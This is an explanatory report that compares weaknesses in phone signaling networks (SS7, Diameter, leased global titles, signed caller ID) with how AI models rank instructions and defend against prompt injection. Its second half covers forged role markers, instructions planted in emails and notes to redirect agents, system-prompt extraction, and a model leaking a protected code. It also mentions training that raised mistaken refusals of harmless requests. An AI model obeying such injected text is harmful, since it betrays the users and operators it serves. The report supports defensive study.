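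Many carriers connect through transit companies and roaming hubs so they don't have to arrange a separate link with every partner. Some of these middlemen also correct incompatible messages or steer travelers toward a preferred network, which requires reading the traffic and sometimes changing it. The 5G standard has a second mode for them, in which the gateways hide the most sensitive parts of a message but let approved middlemen alter other parts. Each middleman must sign its changes, so the receiving carrier can see who changed what and reject any change its agreements don't allow.

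Encrypting messages between carriers' gateways improves on Diameter, where a middleman could alter a message without leaving evidence. But a small carrier may not want to run its own gateway and can hire a transit company to run one. The encryption then ends at the transit company, which can read everything the gateway was supposed to protect.

Even a direct connection proves only which carrier's gateway sent a message. It would not have stopped location requests from a carrier owned by a security ministry, or interception from hijacked equipment of the kind SilentAir used, as long as the messages left through the carrier's real gateway. The gateways also protect roaming only when both carriers have built a complete 5G network, and most 5G phones still roam over Diameter.

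### Rules on leasing

Confirming a sender's identity is of limited use if the identity's owner has rented it to someone else. In early 2023, GSMA published a code of conduct for leasing global titles. Later that spring, a post on its website, *Global Title leasing, is it time to just stop?* (2023), reported that businesses had used leased global titles to deliver login codes for banks and healthcare companies, and to check a bank customer's location when a transaction looked suspicious. By 2023, according to the post, no service strictly needed a leased global title.

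GSMA still did not call for a ban. It asked lessors to investigate their customers, monitor their traffic, and revoke the addresses of any who misused them. Other carriers were supposed to block those addresses and warn one another, so that an expelled lessee could not rent again elsewhere. Lessors and transit companies can declare to GSMA that they follow the code, but the declaration is voluntary. The code also makes the lessor, which collects the lessee's rent, mainly responsible for checking the lessee. An honest lessor might do this well, but one that preferred not to know about misuse could decline to sign the declaration, or sign it and check less carefully.

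Ofcom, the British communications regulator, decided that the industry's own efforts had not been enough. On April 22, 2025, it banned new leases of global titles created from UK mobile numbers. Existing leases had to end by April 22, 2026, except for two uses, which could continue until October 22, 2026. Ofcom also issued guidance on how carriers should prevent misuse of the global titles they keep for themselves.

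The ban's main advantage over the code is that it does not leave the decision to the lessor. But Ofcom controls only British numbers, so some surveillance companies will probably rent addresses elsewhere. The ban should make British addresses less useful to them, but it may not make British phone users much harder to find. It is too early to measure either effect because the last extension ended only in October 2026.

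### Signed caller ID

The United States has tested authentication on a large scale against a different telephone problem. Callers can often make a false number appear on the recipient's screen, which helps them impersonate a bank or a neighbor. Under a caller ID system called STIR/SHAKEN, the carrier where a call starts must attach a digital signature. The carrier that delivers the call can then check who signed it and whether the number has been changed since. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the system, and the FCC required large carriers to adopt it on their internet-based networks by the end of June 2021.

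The signature includes one of three levels of attestation, which indicate how much the signing carrier knows.

| Level | What the signing carrier vouches for | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, and the customer may use the number | A subscriber calling from their own line |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use the number | A business whose own switchboard supplies the number |
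| C (gateway) | Only where it received the call | A call arriving from abroad |

None of the levels describes the purpose of the call. A fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way can qualify for an A, and the signature will be accurate. A carrier can also give an A to a caller who does not qualify for one.

In January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the calls. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put several thousand of them on the network, had signed them at level A. It had relied on a general assurance from its customer, a calling company, that the numbers would be legitimate. The signatures were cryptographically valid, so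 a carrier that checked them would have found nothing wrong. Lingo later paid $1 million to settle with the FCC.

This case shows that unlawful calls can carry valid signatures, but not how often they do. It also shows the system's main benefit, which is that a signature identifies a company that vouched for the call. That gives investigators somewhere to start and the regulator someone to punish. But the signature did not protect voters looking at their screens, and may even have made them trust the call more.

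Leasing out global titles closely resembles Lingo's mistake, because the carrier also lends its name to customers it may not have properly checked.

### The report that CISA withheld

In June 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) received *U.S. Telecommunications Insecurity 2022*, a 111-page report it had commissioned from independent experts. The public could not read it until November 19, 2026, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, released a redacted copy it had obtained through a lawsuit.

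The report covers both SS7 and Diameter. Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the report's conclusion that American networks had "major structural vulnerabilities" and could be "readily compromised from anywhere in the world". The experts called the situation "perilous". Politico's coverage, in a passage reproduced by EPIC, identifies the largest threat as the combination of unlawfully acquired data and malicious access to American networks.

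In a July 2025 speech, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat whose staff had read the report, connected its contents with foreign companies that remotely run the networks of rural American carriers (Wyden, 2025). He and other senators had worried in 2021 that such contractors might work with surveillance companies and give authoritarian governments trusted access to American networks. If so, a firewall that screened only for suspicious foreign carriers would miss this other route into the network.

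The report's recommendations included more regulation of the industry, according to Kevin Briggs, a former senior CISA official who helped commission it. Wyden's office described them as an overhaul that could have strengthened American networks. CISA did not adopt them. It argued in court that the report contained technical claims without the information needed to verify them. That may be a fair criticism, but keeping the report secret made the problem worse, because outside experts could not check the claims.

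CISA had many opportunities to publish the report. In *Wyden Calls for Release of Unclassified Report on National Security Threats*, the senator says he began asking for it in July 2022. CISA let his staff read the report at its office in 2023 but refused to give them copies, even though it was unclassified. EPIC (2025) filed its complaint on June 4, 2025, more than a year after requesting the report under the Freedom of Information Act. Communications Daily's *CISA Plans to Release 2022 Report on US Telecom Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that the Senate unanimously passed a bill that July to force publication, and that CISA announced the next day that it would release the report. The public did not see it for almost 16 more months.

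Briggs told Bloomberg that his superiors had blocked publication of a warning about carriers because they feared damaging CISA's relationship with the telecommunications industry. CISA declined to comment on the story, so this is one former employee's account.

Wyden has gone further, arguing that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon attacks, in which a suspected Chinese group broke into at least nine American telecommunications and broadband companies. The evidence about signaling gives his claim little support. A former official told Bloomberg that the group used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but that official and another said the group did not get into the networks that way. Mandatory standards might have helped by making carriers secure their other systems, but nobody can know whether Congress would have passed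 them.

### The carriers' defense

CTIA, the trade body for American mobile carriers, disputes that its members have a serious signaling problem. When the FCC asked about SS7 and Diameter in 2024, CTIA replied that AT&T, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon had detected no signaling attacks on their networks since 2018. It credited technology upgrades and said that attacks still common in other regions were not occurring in the United States.

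Briggs, writing in a personal capacity while still at CISA, gave the FCC a very different account. According to IT Brew's *CISA official warns US telecom networks are vulnerable to spying*, he described numerous attacks on people in the United States and suspected that they were only a small part of the total. He had also seen information he considered reliable that American carriers had leased global titles to foreign entities.

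The two accounts could both be true, because CTIA reported what four carriers had detected, and a carrier cannot detect an attack that its equipment fails to recognize. There is better evidence for some earlier attacks. In 2018, Wyden disclosed that one carrier had told his staff about breaches in which someone used SS7 to track people in the United States. The carrier had reported these breaches to the government. For the years since, the public has the carriers' assurance and an official's warning, but no independent measurement to show which is right. Commsrisk pointed out that the FCC had not reviewed SS7 security since 2018 or Diameter security since 2020.

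After the report came out, CTIA said that it contained no new findings affecting network security and that American 4G and 5G networks do not use SS7. The second point is partly persuasive, because American carriers have closed most of their older networks, which should leave attackers fewer opportunities. But 4G uses Diameter, which the report also covers, and GSMA says SS7 is still widely used for roaming, calls and texted login codes. An American who travels to a country with older networks may still depend on SS7.

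The carriers have a better argument against detailed rules, which is that attackers change their methods and a rule could make companies spend money on last year's problem. Senator Ted Cruz makes this case for a bill that he and Senator Mark Warner introduced in September 2026. Under the bill, a group from government and industry would write best practices within 18 months of passage and review them every two years or after a major incident (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Independent assessors could certify carriers, but participation would be voluntary.

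Warner and Ron Wyden had asked officials to press the FCC for mandatory minimum standards, in a letter that Wyden's office described in *Wyden, Warner Demand Release of CISA Report*. The voluntary approach is weak because carriers with poor security have the most reason to avoid an assessment. David Simpson, a former head of the FCC's public safety bureau, complained in Inside Cybersecurity's *FCC reviews comments on 'SS7' security implementation* (2024) that after a year there was "no clue as to whether the voluntary approach is even making a dent".

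### Why the weaknesses lasted

Later safeguards fell short partly because carriers had to stay compatible with older systems. A carrier that stopped accepting SS7 would lose contact with partners that support nothing else, so new protections usually run alongside the old protocol. Similarly, a caller ID signature can be lost when a call crosses older equipment. But old equipment doesn't explain why carriers left Diameter's protections off, since Diameter had them from the beginning. Carriers probably did so because they gained little from encryption until their partners adopted it too, and no partner wanted to pay for it first.

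Checking each hop separately further weakened the safeguards. End-to-end checks are better, but they cover a message only from the point where it is signed. A carrier's gateway adds the 5G signature, and the originating carrier adds the caller ID signature. Neither signature shows whether a lessee, employee or intruder caused the message to be sent.

The safeguards also conflicted with some companies' financial interests. A carrier that leases out an address would lose rent by stopping its customer from tracking people, and it bears little of the harm because those people are usually another carrier's customers in another country. Transit companies have a milder conflict, because they earn fees for carrying traffic and would have to spend money to inspect it.

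Regulators can change that calculation within their own countries. American carriers must refuse calls that come directly from a company the FCC has removed from its robocall database, and in August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies at once. Some of their owners may return under new names, but removal still takes effect nationwide. The international signaling network has no equivalent. GSMA can publish a code and circulate warnings, but it relies on lessors to cancel leases and on hundreds of carriers to block addresses one by one.

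The lack of an international body with the power to expel carriers is probably the most important of the four causes. A carrier that risked losing all its roaming partners would have a strong reason to find out who was renting its addresses, even if SS7 itself never changed. But expulsion would leave the carrier's innocent customers without service abroad, and governments would resist it when it was applied to their own carriers.

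## How do AI models rank instructions, and how well do they keep to the ranking?

The protection that role labels offer a language model depends on how reliably the model applies the ranking. The labels don't create a barrier like the one phone carriers had, which could keep callers off the signaling network even when a carrier couldn't tell who was using another carrier's address.

### From separate messages to one sequence

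The harness first sorts text into messages and gives each message a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, lists five roles: system (messages from OpenAI), developer (messages from whoever builds the application, usually an operator), user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) and tool.

The application sets these roles, and the model cannot change them. This provides real protection, because someone who writes a web page cannot choose the system label for its text. But a role records only where the application put the text. OpenAI describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data it wants the model to have, and developers can submit assistant messages that no model wrote. The model also cannot determine whether there is a user separate from the developer.

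A template then joins the messages into one sequence, with markers that show where each message begins and ends and what role it has. Providers reserve certain tokens for these markers. If someone types a marker's characters into an email, properly written software turns them into ordinary tokens, so the sender cannot use them to close the tool message and open a new one under the user's label.

They do much less about the words inside those boundaries. A model may even respond to an imitation marker. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of weaknesses in harnesses, cites an experiment in which forged role markers made tool output look more privileged than it was.

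Once the template has done its work, the model can begin its calculation. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, write out the step at which earlier text influences what comes next. A model contains many attention heads, small components that each collect information from the tokens so far. A head's output is

o = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_T v_T

where T is the number of tokens, each v is a list of numbers representing what the head takes from one token, and each α is the weight the head gives that token. The weights add up to 1. The sum covers every token, whether it came from the provider's system prompt or a stranger's email, and it has no term for authority. A role label can matter only by changing the weights and the lists of numbers, and training determines how much it changes them.

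### Working through a conflict

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, state the ranking formally:

system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

The symbol ≻ means "outranks", and history is the earlier part of the conversation. The model should find every instruction in its input and discard any that conflicts with a higher-ranking one. If I is the set of all the instructions, the model should follow the set

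A = I \ { i ∈ I : some j ∈ I outranks i and conflicts with i }

where the backslash means "without".

In their example, a system prompt forbids sharing project details with anyone outside the company. The user asks the assistant to respond to new emails, and one from an outside address asks when the company will release its next model. That question is an implied instruction to give the release date. It ranks below the system prompt and the user's request, and it conflicts with the system prompt, so the assistant should discard it. The assistant should still follow the user's instruction, because it can reply to the email without giving the date.

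If the user had asked only for a summary, the same email would have been data, and the assistant should have reported what the sender wanted to know. A program that examined the email alone could not tell whether it contained an instruction or was just data.

Kariyappa and Suh also treat an instruction as conflicting if it goes beyond what the higher-ranking parties authorized. A stranger's request to forward the whole inbox therefore conflicts with a user's request for a summary, even though the user never mentioned forwarding.

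### How training teaches the ranking

The idea of training models to rank instructions goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI. They argued that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and strangers. They compared this to a computer on which every program has full control of the machine. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different privileges, and the researchers wanted models to learn something similar.

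A model that ignored everything below the system prompt would be useless, so it has to distinguish harmless instructions from conflicting ones. For example, a user who asks a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish is not undermining the dealer. To teach this distinction, researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels. They then trained the model to respond as though it had received the whole request at once.

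For conflicting instructions, the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it could not carry on without it. In tasks such as translation, any instruction in the text counted as more text to translate.

To prepare the model for indirect injection, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to plant instructions in search results that would mislead the first. They then trained the first model to answer as if the planted text were absent. This deliberately simplified the problem by treating every instruction on a web page as illegitimate, though their paper notes that some are harmless, such as a link inviting the reader to click for a basketball score.

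Wallace and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the result with a copy trained similarly but without the examples about rank. Resistance to attack improved on every main test, by up to 63 percent, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system prompt. They deliberately left some attacks out of the training, including injections through tools other than a browser and attempts to get around the model's safety training. Resistance to these improved by up to 34 percent, which suggests that the model had learned something about rank rather than just memorizing attacks. Merely describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well.

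The training left the model's general abilities about the same but made it more likely to refuse some harmless requests, particularly questions about its system prompt and requests that resembled attacks. The researchers chose test prompts to provoke these mistaken refusals, so ordinary users would probably have seen fewer of them. The researchers also expected the trained model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

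Models can learn the ranking from data that nobody designed to teach it. *When Context Gets Root* points out that training data now includes many chat logs in which the model almost always obeys the system prompt. A model trained on those logs learns to do the same, and its own conversations may later become training data for other models.

### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI has since developed a longer ranking. Its newest Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, groups the company's guidance under five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the part on human intent contains an updated chain of command. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct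 the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier version and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also mention no change to the levels in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026. The scheme has therefore probably kept its general shape since the October 2025 edition, although details may differ. That edition set out these levels:

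| Level | Where its instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a system message | Root |
| Developer | The business building the application, or defaults in the Model Spec | Root and system |
| User | The person using the application, or defaults in the Model Spec | Root, system and developer |
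| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Any higher level, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text | Not applicable; the model treats them as information |

History has no separate level, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. The table ranks parts of messages as well as whole ones, so a quoted email has no authority even when it arrives in a user message. This helps with false provenance, but only if someone has marked the quotation or the model recognizes it. Anthropic also gives operators and users different degrees of trust.

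Root was originally called Platform and had the same authority as System. In September 2025, OpenAI placed it above System so that no message, including one from OpenAI itself, could override it. Most root rules are prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says the company wants a fairly small set of these fixed rules and a larger set of defaults that people can change.

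Separating Root from System may be the scheme's most useful security feature. If someone gains control of the system prompt, the root rules should still apply. They come from training, not from a message in the conversation that an attacker could imitate, so the attacker can only try to get the model to break them.

OpenAI allows a higher-ranking instruction to delegate authority to text at the lowest level, which otherwise has none. In October 2025 it added that a model may sometimes treat tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. This is sensible, because someone who asks a coding agent to contribute to a project probably wants it to follow the contributor instructions in the project's files. But it means the model has to judge whether a stranger's text carries authority.

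The Model Spec describes how OpenAI aims for its models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new edition, quotes OpenAI's warning that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Failures in long conversations

A model can break the ranking by overlooking the higher-ranking instruction, by noticing both instructions but choosing the wrong one, or by choosing the right one and then writing a response that violates it. Kariyappa and Suh studied these failures in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They tested Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, placing zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between a system instruction and a user request that conflicted with it. At each conversation length, they used 541 conflicts over rules such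 as word counts and 1,860 over safety matters such as protecting a secret. A program checked each answer, and a language model then read the reasoning behind each failure to find where it went wrong.

Failures generally became more common as the conversation grew longer, especially for rules about format. With no exchanges in between, Qwen mostly noticed both instructions and chose the wrong one. In longer conversations, it increasingly overlooked the system instruction. In the safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reasoned correctly but then answered incorrectly. In one example, a system prompt contained a secret code and forbade revealing it. The model acknowledged the rule in its reasoning, but its answer restated the system prompt in another form and included the code.

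Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that written reasoning isn't a perfect record of how a model reached its answer, so the proportions of each failure are less certain than the total. A simpler experiment supports their general point. They instructed Gemma to respond only in English, then had the user ask for a French version of the previous answer. With one exchange in between, the model kept to English 61.7 percent of the time. With eight, it never did. The stakes were low, and many developers would not mind a translation. But when the researchers asked the same model whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it could tell almost every time, even though it had often failed to act on the conflict.

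This led them to try two ways of having the model check itself. In the first, a second run of the model looks for conflicts in the input while the first run is writing. If it finds one, the harness throws away the draft, adds a warning and starts again. In the second, the model reviews its finished draft and rewrites it if it breaks a higher-ranking instruction. Reviewing the draft reduced violations of format rules by 81 to 99 percent across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3. It also increased the typical response time by 48 percent, compared with 17 percent for checking the input.

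These are large improvements for a method that needs no new training. Like Bell's guard circuit, however, the method checks the shared channel more carefully but leaves the commands in it. The monitor is also the same model reading the same text, so Schneier's warning about filters that are themselves language models applies.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A user who attempts a direct injection has some authority, so the model has to decide how much of the request to follow. Recent models do well on simple tests of this. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the system card (safety report) that OpenAI published with GPT-5, which lists scores above 99 percent on tests with two levels of authority, such as resisting attempts to extract the system prompt.

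The safety conflicts in Kariyappa and Suh's study were also direct injections, and the results varied more. Gemma followed its system prompt in nearly all of these conflicts, even in long conversations, while Qwen failed more often. In many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's remaining failures, the model recognized the attack and refused, but its refusal quoted the phrase it was supposed to protect.

An indirect injection should be easier to reject, because text from a tool has no authority unless someone has delegated it. The best-known test is AgentDojo, which gives an agent simulated tasks and plants instructions in the tool results. Kariyappa and Suh found that 3.69 percent of these attacks succeeded against Gemma. Either form of self-checking reduced the rate to zero without making the agent less useful. GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had low rates even without self-checking.

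Those figures show that a stranger's email is no longer a dependable way to take over an agent. But sending an email costs almost nothing, so an attack that works once in 27 attempts could still be worth sending to thousands of people. AgentDojo also dates from 2024, so developers have had time to prepare for attacks like the ones in it. Defenses generally look weaker when testers adapt their attacks to them. For GPT-5.3, the best form of self-checking prevented 86 percent of failures under fixed attacks but only 45 percent under adaptive ones, although the two figures come from different tasks.

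Zero successful attacks on AgentDojo also means less than it would on a converted telephone trunk, because the model still reads the planted instructions and the result shows only that it did not follow them in those tests.

### More levels than training covers

An agent may receive instructions from far more sources than a model has roles for. A group chat can have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, whose messages all arrive in the user role. A coding agent may read one set of rules from the company, another from the project and a third from an add-on. Models get little training for this. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a way to teach models five levels of priority, and reports that no published training method had gone beyond three or four.

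In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested how models handle instructions with up to 12 levels of priority. They wrote 853 tasks, about half programming problems and the rest based on 46 real agents. The tasks contained conflicting instructions but no attacks. Each instruction had a numbered tag giving its rank, and a note explained that lower numbers take priority. A typical programming task had 12 style instructions, many of them incompatible, such as different rules for indentation. The model passed only if its program worked and followed every instruction that should have taken priority.

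Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 13 models, passing 42.7 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2 percent. One mistake among a dozen instructions was enough to fail a task, so the scores don't mean that models get most individual conflicts wrong. The researchers' checks also suggest that flaws in the tasks could limit the highest attainable score to around 80 percent.

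A further experiment gives better evidence that ranking itself is hard. The researchers kept the number of instructions the model had to follow constant while raising the number of levels from 6, with no conflicts, to 12, with up to 11 conflicts. Scores fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Since the 6-level version had no conflicts, some of the fall reflects the difficulty of having to choose at all.

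Small changes to the labels also affected the results. The researchers replaced the ranks with arbitrary numbers, where higher numbers took priority, without changing which instructions should win. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4's score fell by 8.4 points and Opus 4.6's by 8.0, while some other models improved. In another test, they shifted the numbers by up to three but kept the order the same. For five of the six models, this changed the pass or fail result on between 8 and 17 percent of tasks. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but a system that compared ranks would give the same result whether an instruction had priority 55 or 57, as long as the order stayed the same.

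More reasoning helped. GPT-5.4's score on the programming tasks rose from 15.5 percent with no reasoning to 60.9 percent at high effort. These models date from early 2026, and OpenAI was on GPT-5.6 by July, so newer models may well score higher.

The test was also harder because, unlike in normal practice, its tags were ordinary text inside a single message and the models had not been trained on them. It therefore measures whether a model can apply a ranking it has just read about, and provides little evidence of how well the model applies the ranking it learned in training. Plain-text tags would also be risky in a real agent, because anyone whose words reached the message could type one.

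### Changing the calculation directly

In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues published V-Steer, a method that adjusts the model's internal calculation while it runs, without retraining. It uses the sum given earlier. For each attention head, V-Steer measures how much the higher-ranking instruction and the lower-ranking one each contribute to the first word of the answer. If the lower-ranking one contributes more, V-Steer multiplies the numbers (the v's) for the higher-ranking instruction by 3.5 and those for the lower-ranking one by 0.25. The model then writes its answer from the altered numbers at almost its normal speed.

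The first tests used simple conflicts between a system instruction and a user instruction, such as whether to answer in English or French. Llama and Qwen models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters followed the system instruction less than 18 percent of the time, and between 70 and 92 percent of the time with V-Steer. Adding a sentence that told the model to always obey the system instruction brought compliance to no more than 32 percent and hardly changed which attention heads favored the user. This fits the earlier finding by Wallace and colleagues that describing the ranking to a model is a poor substitute for training the model to follow it.

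On a broader set of tests, the gains were smaller. The average score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 42.8 to 63.8, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 11.4 to 38.3. The researchers also told the main version of V-Steer exactly which words were in conflict, which is information it would lack in most real agents. A cruder version needs only the role labels, because it treats the whole system message as one side of the conflict and the whole user message as the other. It did nearly as well on most of the plain conflicts, but scored only 46.6 on the broader tests with the larger Qwen model.

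The cruder version also makes the model worse at its task, since it weakens the user message, which usually contains the task. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.1 to 57.6. A gentler setting reduced the loss to about two points, and the model still followed the system instruction 60.6 percent of the time, up from 6.8 percent. All of these models are older and relatively small, so their low starting scores do not show how well the best current models perform.

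In another experiment from the same study, the researchers put both instructions in the user message and attributed one to someone important, such as a chief executive, and the other to someone junior, such as an intern. Without V-Steer, the models followed the more important person between 31 and 61 percent of the time, but they had followed a real system label less than 18 percent of the time. The two tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a claim of authority in the text can influence these models more than the label meant to establish authority.

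Zeng and colleagues then used V-Steer to strengthen the junior person's instruction, and the models followed the senior person's at most 22.5 percent of the time. The method will enforce whichever ranking someone gives it, so anyone relying on it has to trust whoever runs the model and whatever software decides which text ranks higher.

### A reserved marker on a shared line

Before the template joins the messages, the harness keeps them as separate as Bell kept voices and control signals. It tracks which text came from the operator and which came from a web page, and software can use that information without relying on the model. Inside the model, the separation can be stronger or weaker, because the effect of the reserved markers varies with the length of the conversation and the model's training.

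Role labels leave AI agents with in-band signaling, but the model has been trained to give weight to the labels. This is roughly as if Bell had kept its commands on the voice line, put a tone that no caller could produce before every genuine command, and used switches that had learned from experience to favor commands beginning with that tone. Blue boxes would have worked much less often, but a caller who imitated a switch well enough might still have succeeded occasionally, and Bell could not have predicted which imitations would work. Root rules are a partial exception because they are not sent in the channel at all, though the model can still fail to apply them.

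A model that ignored message labels would give the author of a system prompt no more influence than the author of an email. Training a model to respect the labels gives the system prompt's author more influence. The better the model keeps to its ranking, the more an attacker gains by getting text into a high-ranked message, which is why *When Context Gets Root* treats correct labeling as a security requirement.

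## Can software outside the model keep instructions apart from data?

Several designs keep strangers' text away from the model that decides what to do, using the harness's record of where each text came from. Ordinary software enforces this separation, so the separation does not depend on how well a model has learned to respect role labels. These designs come closer than any other defense for AI agents to Bell's separate signaling network.

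### Two models and a controller

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing an assistant between two language models (*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*). The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as email, and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes information between them.

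Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name. When the privileged model requests a summary of VAR1, the controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the result as VAR2 and displays it to the user. The privileged model sees only the two names. If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may try to obey, but the worst it can produce is a misleading summary.

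Willison allows one exception. The controller may pass on an answer that it can check against a fixed list, such as whether an email is a complaint or an invoice. The email's sender can then influence which answer is chosen but cannot write a new instruction.

He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would waste the whole effort. It also treats everything the user types as trusted, so a user who pastes in a stranger's email defeats it.

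### A plan written in advance

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a further weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to send the sales report to a client whose address is in the meeting notes, and someone who can edit the notes has replaced the address with their own. The quarantined model extracts the false address, which the privileged model never sees. The agent then follows the steps the user wanted, but the controller sends the report to the attacker.

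Their remedy is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains in detail. It would handle the sales report as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program: open the notes, have the quarantined model find the address, fetch the report, send it.
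2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It attaches a record to every value, showing where the value came from and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these records capabilities.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address. The plan requires the answer to have the form of an email address, so a paragraph of instructions would not fit. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes.
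4. Before the email tool runs, the interpreter checks a policy, which is a small program that allows or refuses the call. The policy might permit sending only to addresses the user already trusts. For any other address, the agent can ask the user to approve.

If the notes contain an order to delete files, the agent does not carry it out, because the plan includes no deletion and the quarantined model cannot add one. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may affect which branch of an existing plan the agent follows, but it cannot create a new branch. A false address in the notes can reach the policy check, because the plan calls for an address, but the check also receives a record of where the address came from.

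This limits a stranger's text in roughly the way common-channel signaling limited telephone callers, who could then supply a number but not a command.

### Results with and without CaMeL

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among a small team of agents. They set no policies, so their results measure only the effect of planning before reading. For each model, they ran 949 attacks with and without the defense.

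| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on its own, so this benchmark can't show how much protection CaMeL adds. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because a large public competition produced attacks that worked on every frontier model tested. Good training makes successful injections rare, but planning in advance rules out a whole class of them, as long as the software works.

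Fixing the plan in advance also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most of the failures occurred because the plan was already fixed when the agent read something that called for an extra step, which an ordinary agent would have taken.

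Policies seem to reduce task completion more than planning does. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL, run with four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, completed between 13 and 17 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with policies off and four to six with them on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a similar drop on the banking tasks, where CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 67 percent without policies and 37.5 percent with them.

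An agent could run without policies, but it would lose much of its protection against attacks such as supplying a false address. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack into two groups. In 97, the attack needs a tool that the user's task would never call, so planning in advance is normally enough to defeat it. In the other 47, the attack could succeed through steps already in the plan, for example by changing the recipient of a payment.

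A low rate of successful attacks can also be misleading, because an agent that stops halfway is hard to exploit. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL to run on all of AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw's own design, which let a few attacks through. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that CaMeL, running with a model called MiniMax-M2.7, often retrieved the necessary information but stopped before doing what the user had asked, so the attack failed along with the task. Both papers promote rival designs, so CaMeL may not have been tuned as carefully. But the study by Peters-Gill and colleagues, which one of CaMeL's designers helped write, also found a substantial drop in performance.

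Running two models and a longer program also takes more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that this setup used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o.

### Access rules for agents

Another approach lets the model plan as it goes and checks each action against rules the model can't change. Operating systems have long used this method, called mandatory access control, to bind every program to an administrator's rules, whatever the program's user wants. Ji, Wu and colleagues adapted it for agents in SEAgent, a framework described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026).

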